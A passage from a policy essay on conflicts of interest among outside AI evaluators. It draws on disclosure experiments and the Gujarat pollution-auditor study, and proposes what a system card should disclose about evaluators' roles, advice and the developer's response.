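*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, in which people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from a better-informed adviser. The estimators earned money for being accurate, but some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. When advisers disclosed this incentive, the estimators did not discount the advice as much as they should have. Disclosure also led the advisers to exaggerate more.

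Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, got the same result with 97 pairs of people from Pittsburgh. Each adviser saw a grid of 900 dots and learned that 409 of them were filled in. The partner saw only nine of the dots and had to estimate how many of the 900 were filled in. The partner earned $5 for an answer within 10 of the truth. The adviser earned $5 if the partner's estimate was too high, and $10 if it was too high by 100 or more.

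| | Conflict kept secret | Conflict disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average advice | 29 dots too high | 92 dots too high |
| Average estimate | 14 dots too high | 100 dots too high |
| Partners within 10 of the truth | 27.5% | 13% |
| Partners' trust in the advice, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The partners who knew about the conflict said they trusted the advice less, yet on average they didn't discount it. The fall in the share of accurate answers could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the evidence for the differences in advice and estimates was much stronger.

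It is hard to discount a conflicted adviser's advice by the right amount. In a dissertation that shares its title with the coin-jar paper, Cain explains that people would need to know how tempting the adviser finds the money, how seriously she takes her professional duties, and how incentives bias advice in general. People also have trouble ignoring a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. In one study he describes, people turned the last three digits of their phone numbers into a date and then guessed when Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. The dates strongly influenced their guesses.

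Cain gives two reasons why disclosure can make the advice itself worse. One is moral licence, where advisers feel freer to serve themselves because they have warned their audience. The other is strategy, where advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. For example, an adviser who wants a buyer to pay $30 and expects the buyer to knock off $5 after hearing about her commission can suggest $35. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in follow-up experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

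Much bias is unintentional. In a 2006 paper on auditor independence, Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman argued that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict has compromised them. They proposed a theory and reported no new experiment. If they are right, an auditor could disclose a fee, sincerely say that it had made no difference, and be wrong. Readers who think of conflicts mainly as a cause of lying would then discount the auditor's opinion too little, because they would correctly judge the auditor to be honest.

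Disclosure can even increase trust. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that people took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and were more persuaded by the blogger. The effect weakened when people thought carefully about the disclosure. Loewenstein, Sah and Cain write that patients may make the same mistake by assuming that a doctor paid by a drug company must be an expert on its drugs.

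### Following advice one does not trust

People may also follow biased advice because refusing it is awkward. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments in which people chose between two lotteries, A and B, with small prizes such as gift cards and chocolate bars. In tests without an adviser, more than nine in ten preferred A. Each chooser then met an adviser who, in nearly all the pairs, would get a reward only if the chooser picked B. Some advisers had to disclose their incentive in writing, while others had to keep it secret.

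The table shows how many choosers picked B, the worse lottery, when their adviser had a conflict.

| Version of the experiment | Conflict kept secret | Adviser disclosed it | Third party disclosed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 42% | 76% | Not tested |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | Not tested |
| Disclosure by a third party | Not tested | 75% | 53% |
| Disclosure by a third party, varying what the adviser knew | Not tested | 77% | 60% if the adviser knew of the disclosure, 43% if not |
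| Choice made in private | 12% | 42% | Not tested |
| Choice made in front of the adviser, then reconsidered alone | 21% | 71%, falling to 41% | Not tested |
| One prize known only to the adviser | 55% | 82% | Not tested |

In all but the last version, the choosers could see every prize, so the disclosure gave them no information about which lottery was better. They trusted the advice less after hearing about the conflict but felt more pressure to help the adviser. Sah and colleagues compare this pressure to meeting a beggar, because "I gain if you choose B" can easily sound like a request to choose B.

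The evidence for moral licence was weaker here. In the original version, 88% of advisers who disclosed their conflict recommended B, compared with 77% of those who kept it secret, but this difference could be due to chance. The advisers' choices for themselves differed more clearly. Advisers whose partners took their advice and picked B could then play either lottery, and 62% of those who had disclosed their conflict played A, compared with 33% of those who had not.

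Choosers felt less pressure when a third party made the disclosure or when they decided alone. Neither is difficult to arrange. But people may still worry that rejecting advice will look like an accusation of bias. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018) call this worry *Insinuation Anxiety* and examined it in four further experiments, mostly about medical advice.

### Having nothing to disclose

The advisers in all these experiments could not refuse their conflict of interest. But in Sah and Loewenstein's second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could either accept the conflict and earn $10 if their partner overestimated the number of dots by at least 100, or refuse it and earn $5 if their partner's estimate was accurate.

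When their choice stayed secret, 63% of advisers accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. Average advice was 62 dots too high without disclosure and 8 dots too high with it, and the share of partners who got within 10 of the right answer rose from 14% to 35%. With disclosure, most partners didn't have to discount the advice, because their advisers had turned down the conflict and had no reason to mislead them. Advisers who accepted the conflict gave biased advice whether or not they had to disclose it, with no sign that disclosure made the bias worse.

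A third experiment, with 248 pairs, added a group of advisers who could decide whether to disclose. Of these advisers, 24% accepted the conflict, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 39% when the conflict was kept secret. Every adviser who refused the conflict told their partner. Of the 20 who accepted it, 11 disclosed it, mostly because they thought their partners had a right to know.

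Voluntary disclosure probably worked this well because Sah and Loewenstein told partners whenever an adviser had decided not to disclose. Outside a laboratory, people often don't notice when information is missing. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films that studios don't show to critics before release earn more than films with bad reviews, because some people don't suspect that the studio is hiding a bad film.

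Later work has not settled how useful disclosure is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the positive experiments often have little bearing on real life, because disclosure works best when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The dot experiments are open to this criticism because the advisers knew the exact answer. The criticism weakens the deterrence finding less, because that finding depends on advisers refusing a conflict before they give any advice. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, again used coin jars but gave advisers a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

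### Changing who pays and who checks

From 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, so the company under assessment was also the client, as in AI. The auditors measured each factory's pollution three times a year and reported to both the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of another arrangement.

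Under the old system, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But the factories still chose and paid them. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the work would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

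The regulator, the factories and the auditors all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. The regulator allowed for the conflict by treating its review of the reports as a formality. That was sensible, but it left the regulator with almost no usable information, because knowing that auditors favour their clients doesn't reveal which factories are dirty.

The study covered 473 factories. At about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

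- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had independent engineers repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

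All four changed the auditors' incentives without disclosing their conflicts. The repeated readings produced new information, but the researchers used it mainly to monitor the auditors and set their pay, and gave the regulator only summaries after the first year.

Under the old system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, while the engineers found that 59% were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit.

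The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particle readings just under the limit. The factories, especially the dirtiest ones, also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive more accurate reports.

Some audit firms worked under both the old and new systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the factory did not choose or pay them. This is strong evidence that the arrangement affected what they reported, and that the difference did not arise simply because better auditors moved to the new system.

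The study can't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes reinforce each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with some rechecking. Without rechecking, a factory could pay its randomly assigned auditor on the side.

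### What carries over to AI releases

An AI developer is much more like a factory in Gujarat than like the partner in the dot experiments. The partner lost money by following biased advice, but a developer may benefit from a lenient report while the public bears the risk. Kalkar and colleagues note that developers control the terms even when they don't pay, so refusing fees, as METR does, solves only part of the problem.

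The Gujarat case also suggests that approving evaluators is not enough to ensure accurate reporting. Auditors there were certified and subject to rotation rules, but they still misreported because their clients could choose a more lenient auditor. A state designation like California's could have the same weakness if developers remain free to choose among the designated organisations.

Many of the Gujarat auditors, however, appear to have made up readings, while nothing suggests that AI evaluators invent test results. Any bias they have is more likely to come from judgments such as how to count a partly successful attack. Changing who pays may do less to reduce that bias, because an evaluator who believes she is being fair isn't consciously trading accuracy for money.

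Rechecking would help in either case. It may even be easier for AI than for factories, because a saved checkpoint stays the same while a factory's pollution varies from week to week. A second group could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests and score the ambiguous results without seeing the original scores. Developers would have to keep the checkpoint and give the second group access. An embedded assessment that relies on conversations with staff would be much harder to recheck.

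Random assignment would be hard with so few evaluators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. If only three organisations can test a model's biological abilities and one of them advised the developer, only two would be left to assign at random. Central payment doesn't require many evaluators, so it could be introduced first.

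Accurate reports also affected the factories because the regulator acted on violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to roughly one in ten of the factories that later submitted audits. In most places, no regulator backs an AI evaluator's report with similar penalties, so better evaluations might change AI releases less than better audits changed pollution.

The social pressure to follow advice, seen in the laboratory results, matters little to someone reading a system card alone, but it could matter inside a developer. If an embedded evaluator tells a manager that the company needs better monitoring, and adds that his own organisation sells a monitoring product, the manager may find it uncomfortable to refuse. Based on the lottery experiments, someone else should tell the manager about the product, and the manager should decide after the evaluator has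 left.

Experts and regulators are also more likely than most people to think carefully about a disclosure, so they may be less inclined to treat a payment as a sign of expertise. They will still find it hard to adjust for the bias. In the dot experiments, the partners knew that the adviser wanted a high estimate. Readers of an AI evaluation may not even know the direction of the bias, since commercial motives can push the evaluator either way. If the evaluator reports that 8% of attacks got through and the limit is 10%, a reader who knows about those motives still can't tell whether the true figure is 6% or 12%.

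Disclosure therefore seems most promising for conflicts that evaluators can avoid, such as fees, shares and follow-up contracts, but readers have to be able to see who avoided them. OpenAI's account of its payment policy doesn't name the assessors that decline the money, so they miss some of the credit that motivated advisers in the experiments. Evaluators can't avoid needing access, so disclosing that need won't deter anyone. The backfire experiments also give some reason to worry about moral licence, although nobody knows whether AI evaluators would react as the strangers in the Pittsburgh experiments did.

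Reputation might restrain evaluators. Sah and colleagues cite experiments in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers faced sanctions or dealt with the same person repeatedly. A small field helps here, because regulators and journalists deal with the same few evaluators repeatedly. But developers do too, and they choose whom to invite back; in Gujarat, a reputation for leniency brought auditors business.

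These experiments tested the disclosure of conflicts, so they provide much weaker evidence about disclosing an outsider's role or advice, which is easier for readers to interpret. Someone who learns that METR reviewed a developer's method but did not audit the model can correct a mistaken belief without estimating anyone's bias. If a system card stated that an evaluator had recommended a delay, readers could ask the developer about it.

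Disclosure might also change what developers do. Sah and Loewenstein cite a study which found that Los Angeles restaurants improved their hygiene once they had to display their inspection grades. A developer that had to publish the advice it rejected might take that advice more seriously, or at least prepare a better reason for rejecting it. The comparison is loose, because diners can easily understand a grade and eat somewhere else, while a recommendation about a model's safeguards takes expertise to interpret and most of the people at risk can't opt out of the release.

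## What should a full disclosure contain?

Readers can ask a developer why it rejected a recommendation only if they know that an outside evaluator made one. To judge the answer, they also need to know what the evaluator had seen and what the developer did next. Several groups have proposed what developers and evaluators should publish, but they ask for much more about test methods than about the evaluator's part in the release decision.

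### What the published proposals cover

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, describe four levels of public disclosure for an embedded assessment:

- The public learns nothing, not even that the assessment took place.
- The evaluator names the developer and gives the purpose and dates, but no findings.
- The evaluator publishes a summary of the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations.
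- The evaluator publishes a detailed report, which adds the methods and the evidence for each finding.

The sentence "Outside experts tested the model before release" doesn't reach the second level, since it doesn't give the purpose or dates of the testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that even the second level can create a false sense of security, because people may take the existence of an assessment as a sign that the developer's practices are adequate.

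Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would respond with its own report, stating which recommendations it will adopt, how and by when, and why it declines the others. It would then publish progress updates. They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block the findings and leave the public with only the purpose and dates. This might persuade reluctant companies to take part. However, Charnock and colleagues' final recommendation is a guarantee that developers cannot block findings, which seems right.

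Inside the company, a named senior employee would be accountable for the response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that did not resolve them. Charnock and colleagues do not specify what should trigger this escalation. A recommendation against a release is an obvious candidate, and the evaluator would need to reach the board before the launch, since a quarterly report could come too late.

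The proposal mainly concerns how companies use AI internally, so it doesn't fully suit release decisions. For instance, the evaluator's report would list recommendations "that have not yet been addressed". If the developer fixed a problem before the report came out, the recommendation might never appear, and readers wouldn't learn that the evaluator had made a difference.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers the decision itself in more detail. It is a checklist of 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Most of the criteria are about methods, but five cover how the developer interpreted the results. The developer must say how its conclusions about risk affected what it did, and what evidence could have changed those conclusions. It must also say how long its safety staff had to consider the results before deployment,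 and whether any notable disagreements arose. If any did, the developer gets full credit only if it summarises them and explains how it dealt with them, such as by telling senior leaders before they decided.

In one of McCaslin and colleagues' invented examples, three of the eight core members of a safety team disagree with how the others interpret the risk. An outside panel backs the majority by two votes to one, and the company's leaders keep the risk rating but add monitoring. A reader can see how much support the objection had and how the company responded. But STREAM does not require the developer to say whether the people who disagreed were employees or outsiders, and it requires little information about an outsider's relationship with the company.

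In its guidance for the international network of government institutes, the Canadian AI Safety Institute does ask evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer and any potential conflicts of interest, so that readers can judge whether they need further independent tests. It doesn't ask for recommendations or the developer's response. This is understandable in guidance for evaluators, who may never learn what the developer did.

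In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) also call for disclosing how the developer chose the evaluator, who paid, and what access, time and computing power the evaluator had. They scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only three gave any information about selection, conflicts of interest or contracts. Even those three mostly described the people who took part in human comparison tests. Many of the 20 were developers' own papers, where the choice of evaluator is hardly an issue. But the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes also scored zero on this, so evaluators had as much to improve as developers. Some evaluators, such as SecureBio, have since improved.

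METR's *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* (June 2025) sets out areas for transparency about risk, along with technical questions a developer could answer. Those answers would help readers judge the model. A disclosure about outside evaluators has a narrower purpose, which is to help readers judge what the evaluators' work adds to the developer's claims.

Charnock and colleagues, McCaslin and colleagues, and the Canadian institute do not ask developers to state whether they sought an outsider's view on the release. Yet that disclosure would do the most to correct the common assumption that an outsider who tested a model must have approved it.

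### Eleven items

The table draws on the proposals and the cases described earlier. Each item is there because omitting it could mislead a reasonable reader.

| Item | What a reader might wrongly assume without it | Who should state it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Someone who read the developer's paper had tested the model | Developer, in words the outsider accepts |
| Question asked | A test of hacking also covered biology | Outsider |
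| Who chose the outsider | A neutral body picked it | Developer |
| Access and time, including the version tested | Finding no danger in four days means there was none to find | Outsider |
| Payment and conflicts | The outsider had no stake in the result and no part in designing what it judged | Outsider, with the developer confirming payments |
| Findings | The outsider found no problems | Outsider |
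| Recommendations | The outsider was content with what it found | Outsider |
| View on release, sought or given | The outsider approved the release | Both |
| Developer's response, with reasons | The developer did everything the outsider asked | Developer |
| Redactions | The published report is complete | Outsider |
| Disagreement | Everyone accepted the developer's conclusion | Whoever disagrees |

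The most important things to disclose are the outside evaluator's role, its view on release, and the developer's response. Omitting the evaluator's advice to delay could mislead readers about what it found, whereas without knowing its fee they would be unsure how much to trust its findings.

When a developer describes its response to an evaluator's findings, it should also say whether it had already planned any of the changes it made. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Opus 4 when it said it had found the missing dataset itself, which kept readers from giving Apollo too much credit for the fix.

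A disclosure should also state what would make findings about the tested version out of date. Staufer and colleagues, who recommend this, give substantial further training and a change in how people use the model as examples. None of the 20 reports they studied included such a statement. An evaluator could write, "These results do not apply if the developer retrains the model or changes the filter."

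A disclosure may need only one sentence about redactions. METR states at the top of its *Frontier Risk Report* that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. An outside evaluator that can't truthfully say this should say which conclusions the redactions weaken.

### Who should speak, and when

The table's general rule is that whoever knows a fact first-hand should state it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts of a model report they know best, mainly because this saves the company time. It also stops the developer from paraphrasing a warning as a suggestion. For example, a company could report "do not release" as "the evaluator noted opportunities to strengthen our safeguards".

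The developer and the evaluator should each state whether the evaluator gave a view on the release, because they may remember it differently. OpenAI and METR could not quite agree on how many of METR's gpt-oss recommendations OpenAI had adopted, even though they had a written list. If the two sides differ about what was said on a phone call, readers are better off seeing both accounts.

All of this should appear in the system card, with a link to any longer report. McCaslin and colleagues give no credit for information available only outside the model report. The rule seems strict but justified, because few readers will search an evaluator's website for a warning they don't know about.

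On the day of the release, the developer should publish its reasons for rejecting the advice, since it must have had some when it made the decision. A timetable for later improvements can wait for the follow-up report that Charnock and colleagues propose, and the outsider's full report may also take longer. METR has proposed a similar split for investigating incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A full investigation might take weeks or months, but a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

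Companies often publish no system card for models that they use only internally or whose release they cancel. Quarterly reports would suit these models and, as Charnock and colleagues point out, would match the default schedule on which developers already send California summaries of the risks from internal use. A developer could explain, for example, that an evaluator had advised against giving an internal model access to the open internet, and describe what the company had done about it.

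### Informal, late and conflicting advice

Outsiders often give advice in calls or over lunch, so a developer can reliably disclose the parts relevant to its decision only if someone writes them down.

The simplest solution is for the developer to send every outsider the same written question once the results are in: "Do you have a view on whether we should release this model, and on what conditions?" The outsider could give a view, say that it has none or decline to answer. The system card would report this answer in place of the outsider's earlier remarks. For example, if a researcher said on Monday that she would hold the model back, but changed her mind on Thursday after seeing more data, the card would omit Monday's remark. It would still include any remark that had already led the developer to change something, because dropping it would hide the outsider's influence.

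A developer that chooses not to ask an outside evaluator about release should have to write, "We did not ask for a view on release." Some developers may have good reasons, especially if the evaluator tested only one narrow ability, and they can give them in the same sentence.

Advice that arrives after a release cannot have influenced it, but may lead the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. The developer should add this advice to the system card with a date and leave the original text unchanged. Otherwise, readers could mistake a favourable later review for one of the reasons for the release. METR's review of Claude Opus 4.6, for example, relied partly on the weeks of public use that followed the release. The developer should publish advice to withdraw a model within days, because people are using the model in the meantime. Less urgent recommendations could wait for the next quarterly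 report.

When outside organisations disagree about a release, the system card should give each one's view, the question it examined and the access it had, rather than a count of votes. Suppose that two organisations favour releasing a model and a third opposes it. The developer could truthfully write "Most of our outside experts supported the release", but that could mislead readers if only the third organisation had tested the model's biological abilities. The developer can also explain which argument it found more convincing. If the organisations saw each other's views before giving their own, the system card should say so, because their agreement is then weaker evidence.

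The list must also include everyone the developer engaged, including evaluators that withdrew or never finished. Otherwise, a developer could hide any disagreement by leaving out the outsiders who disagreed.

### A worked example

An invented developer, Calder, asks two organisations to examine a model called Heron. One warns against the release, and the other finds a weakness that Calder fixes only in part. Calder's system card might contain this sentence:

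> Two independent organisations tested Heron before release, and we strengthened our safeguards and evaluations in response to their feedback.

A full disclosure would take about 160 words:

> We at Calder chose and paid two outside organisations, Northgate, an evaluator, and Pell, a reviewer. Northgate tested the final version for eight days and broke the hacking safeguards in 14 of 100 attempts. We asked for its view on release, and it recommended waiting until fewer than 5 in 100 attempts succeeded. We added a filter we had not planned, measured a success rate of 6 in 100 ourselves, and released on schedule because the remaining attacks took expert skill. Northgate has not tested the filter and still recommends waiting. It reports no conflicts of interest. Pell spent three days judging whether our biology tests, one of which it had helped to design, supported our claim of low risk. It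 found the tests too easy and recommended adding laboratory questions and a trial with novices. We added the questions but declined the trial, which would have taken ten weeks. We did not ask Pell about release, and it gave no view. We removed attack details from Northgate's report, and Northgate says this does not affect its conclusions. Both organisations have approved this wording.

The short version is wrong to say that both organisations tested Heron, because Pell only reviewed Calder's tests. "Independent" also overstates Pell's separation from Calder, because Pell had helped design one of those tests. Calder did strengthen its safeguards in response to feedback, but saying so may mislead readers the most, because it suggests that both organisations were satisfied.

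The full version doesn't prove that Calder was wrong to release Heron. With only 100 attempts, the difference between 6 and 5 could easily be due to chance. One reader might decide that Calder had come close enough and that another month's delay would have achieved little. Another might worry that Calder's staff attacked the new filter less skilfully than Northgate would have. Both would know what to ask Calder, and a regulator would know that Northgate should test the filter.

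The disclosure covers less evidence than even the summary reports Charnock and colleagues describe. But it includes the fact that one organisation advised against the release and the other was never asked, which a detailed 60-page report could leave out.

### What would it cost?

Writing a disclosure like Calder's would take little time. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. Staufer and colleagues worry about the burden on smaller evaluators, who are often short of time, so a standard form would help. Most of the delay would probably come from lawyers and negotiations over the wording. The developer and the outsider could avoid some of that delay by agreeing on the form before the work starts.

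The security risk also looks small. An attacker would learn from Calder's disclosure that some attacks still work and that they take skill, but not how to carry them out. McCaslin and colleagues would let the developer leave more sensitive details out of the public report if it gave them to an independent party, such as a government institute, which would then make a statement about them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute similarly distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer. In rare cases, even the subject of a warning could help an attacker find an unfixed flaw. The developer could then disclose that an outsider had advised against the release, and wait until it had fixed the flaw to explain why. It is hard to think of a case where disclosing the advice without the reasons would be dangerous.

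A more serious objection is that disclosure creates legal risk for the developer. If someone used Heron to break into a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers would certainly quote the sentence about Northgate's recommendation. Calder's own lawyers would foresee this and might tell staff not to ask outsiders for their views, or not to hire outsiders likely to object. Charnock and colleagues report a similar fear about embedded assessments, that developers may hesitate to share incident reports and board minutes because a court could later order their disclosure.

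Publishing the advice makes a lawsuit more likely, but the advice would usually exist in an email anyway, and the hospital's lawyers might obtain it. Publishing it could also help Calder by showing that the company considered the warning and had a reason for going ahead.

A legislature could go further and stop plaintiffs from using published disclosures as evidence, but this would be too generous to companies that reject advice. American federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that it was negligent, partly to avoid discouraging repairs. A similar rule for rejected advice could deprive an injured hospital of its best evidence, and a company could protect itself from the consequences of ignoring a warning simply by publishing it.

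Outsiders may also become less frank if they fear losing future work over published advice. Asking every outsider the same question before every release would reduce this pressure, since answering would be routine, but wouldn't remove it. Northgate could still say it had no view. If the evaluators in a field nearly always said this, readers would at least know not to treat their involvement as approval. Employees need more protection. McCaslin and colleagues' example gives the number of staff who disagreed and their reasons without naming anyone, and most real disclosures could do the same.

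Finally, people might blame outside evaluators for decisions the evaluators did not make. If Heron helped someone make a dangerous pathogen, journalists might ask why Pell had let it through. The full disclosure protects Pell better than the short sentence does, because it shows that Pell found the biology tests too easy and that nobody asked Pell about the release. An evaluator that did recommend a release should expect criticism if its reasons were poor, but the developer still made the decision and should say so.

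Lawsuits against outside evaluators are harder to prevent. Charnock and colleagues suggest a contractual safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue an evaluator for work done in good faith and within the agreed scope. That would protect Northgate from Calder, but not from the hospital. Evaluators that give views on releases may therefore need insurance or a promise from the developer to cover their legal costs. Such a promise would be another financial tie that the disclosure would have to mention.
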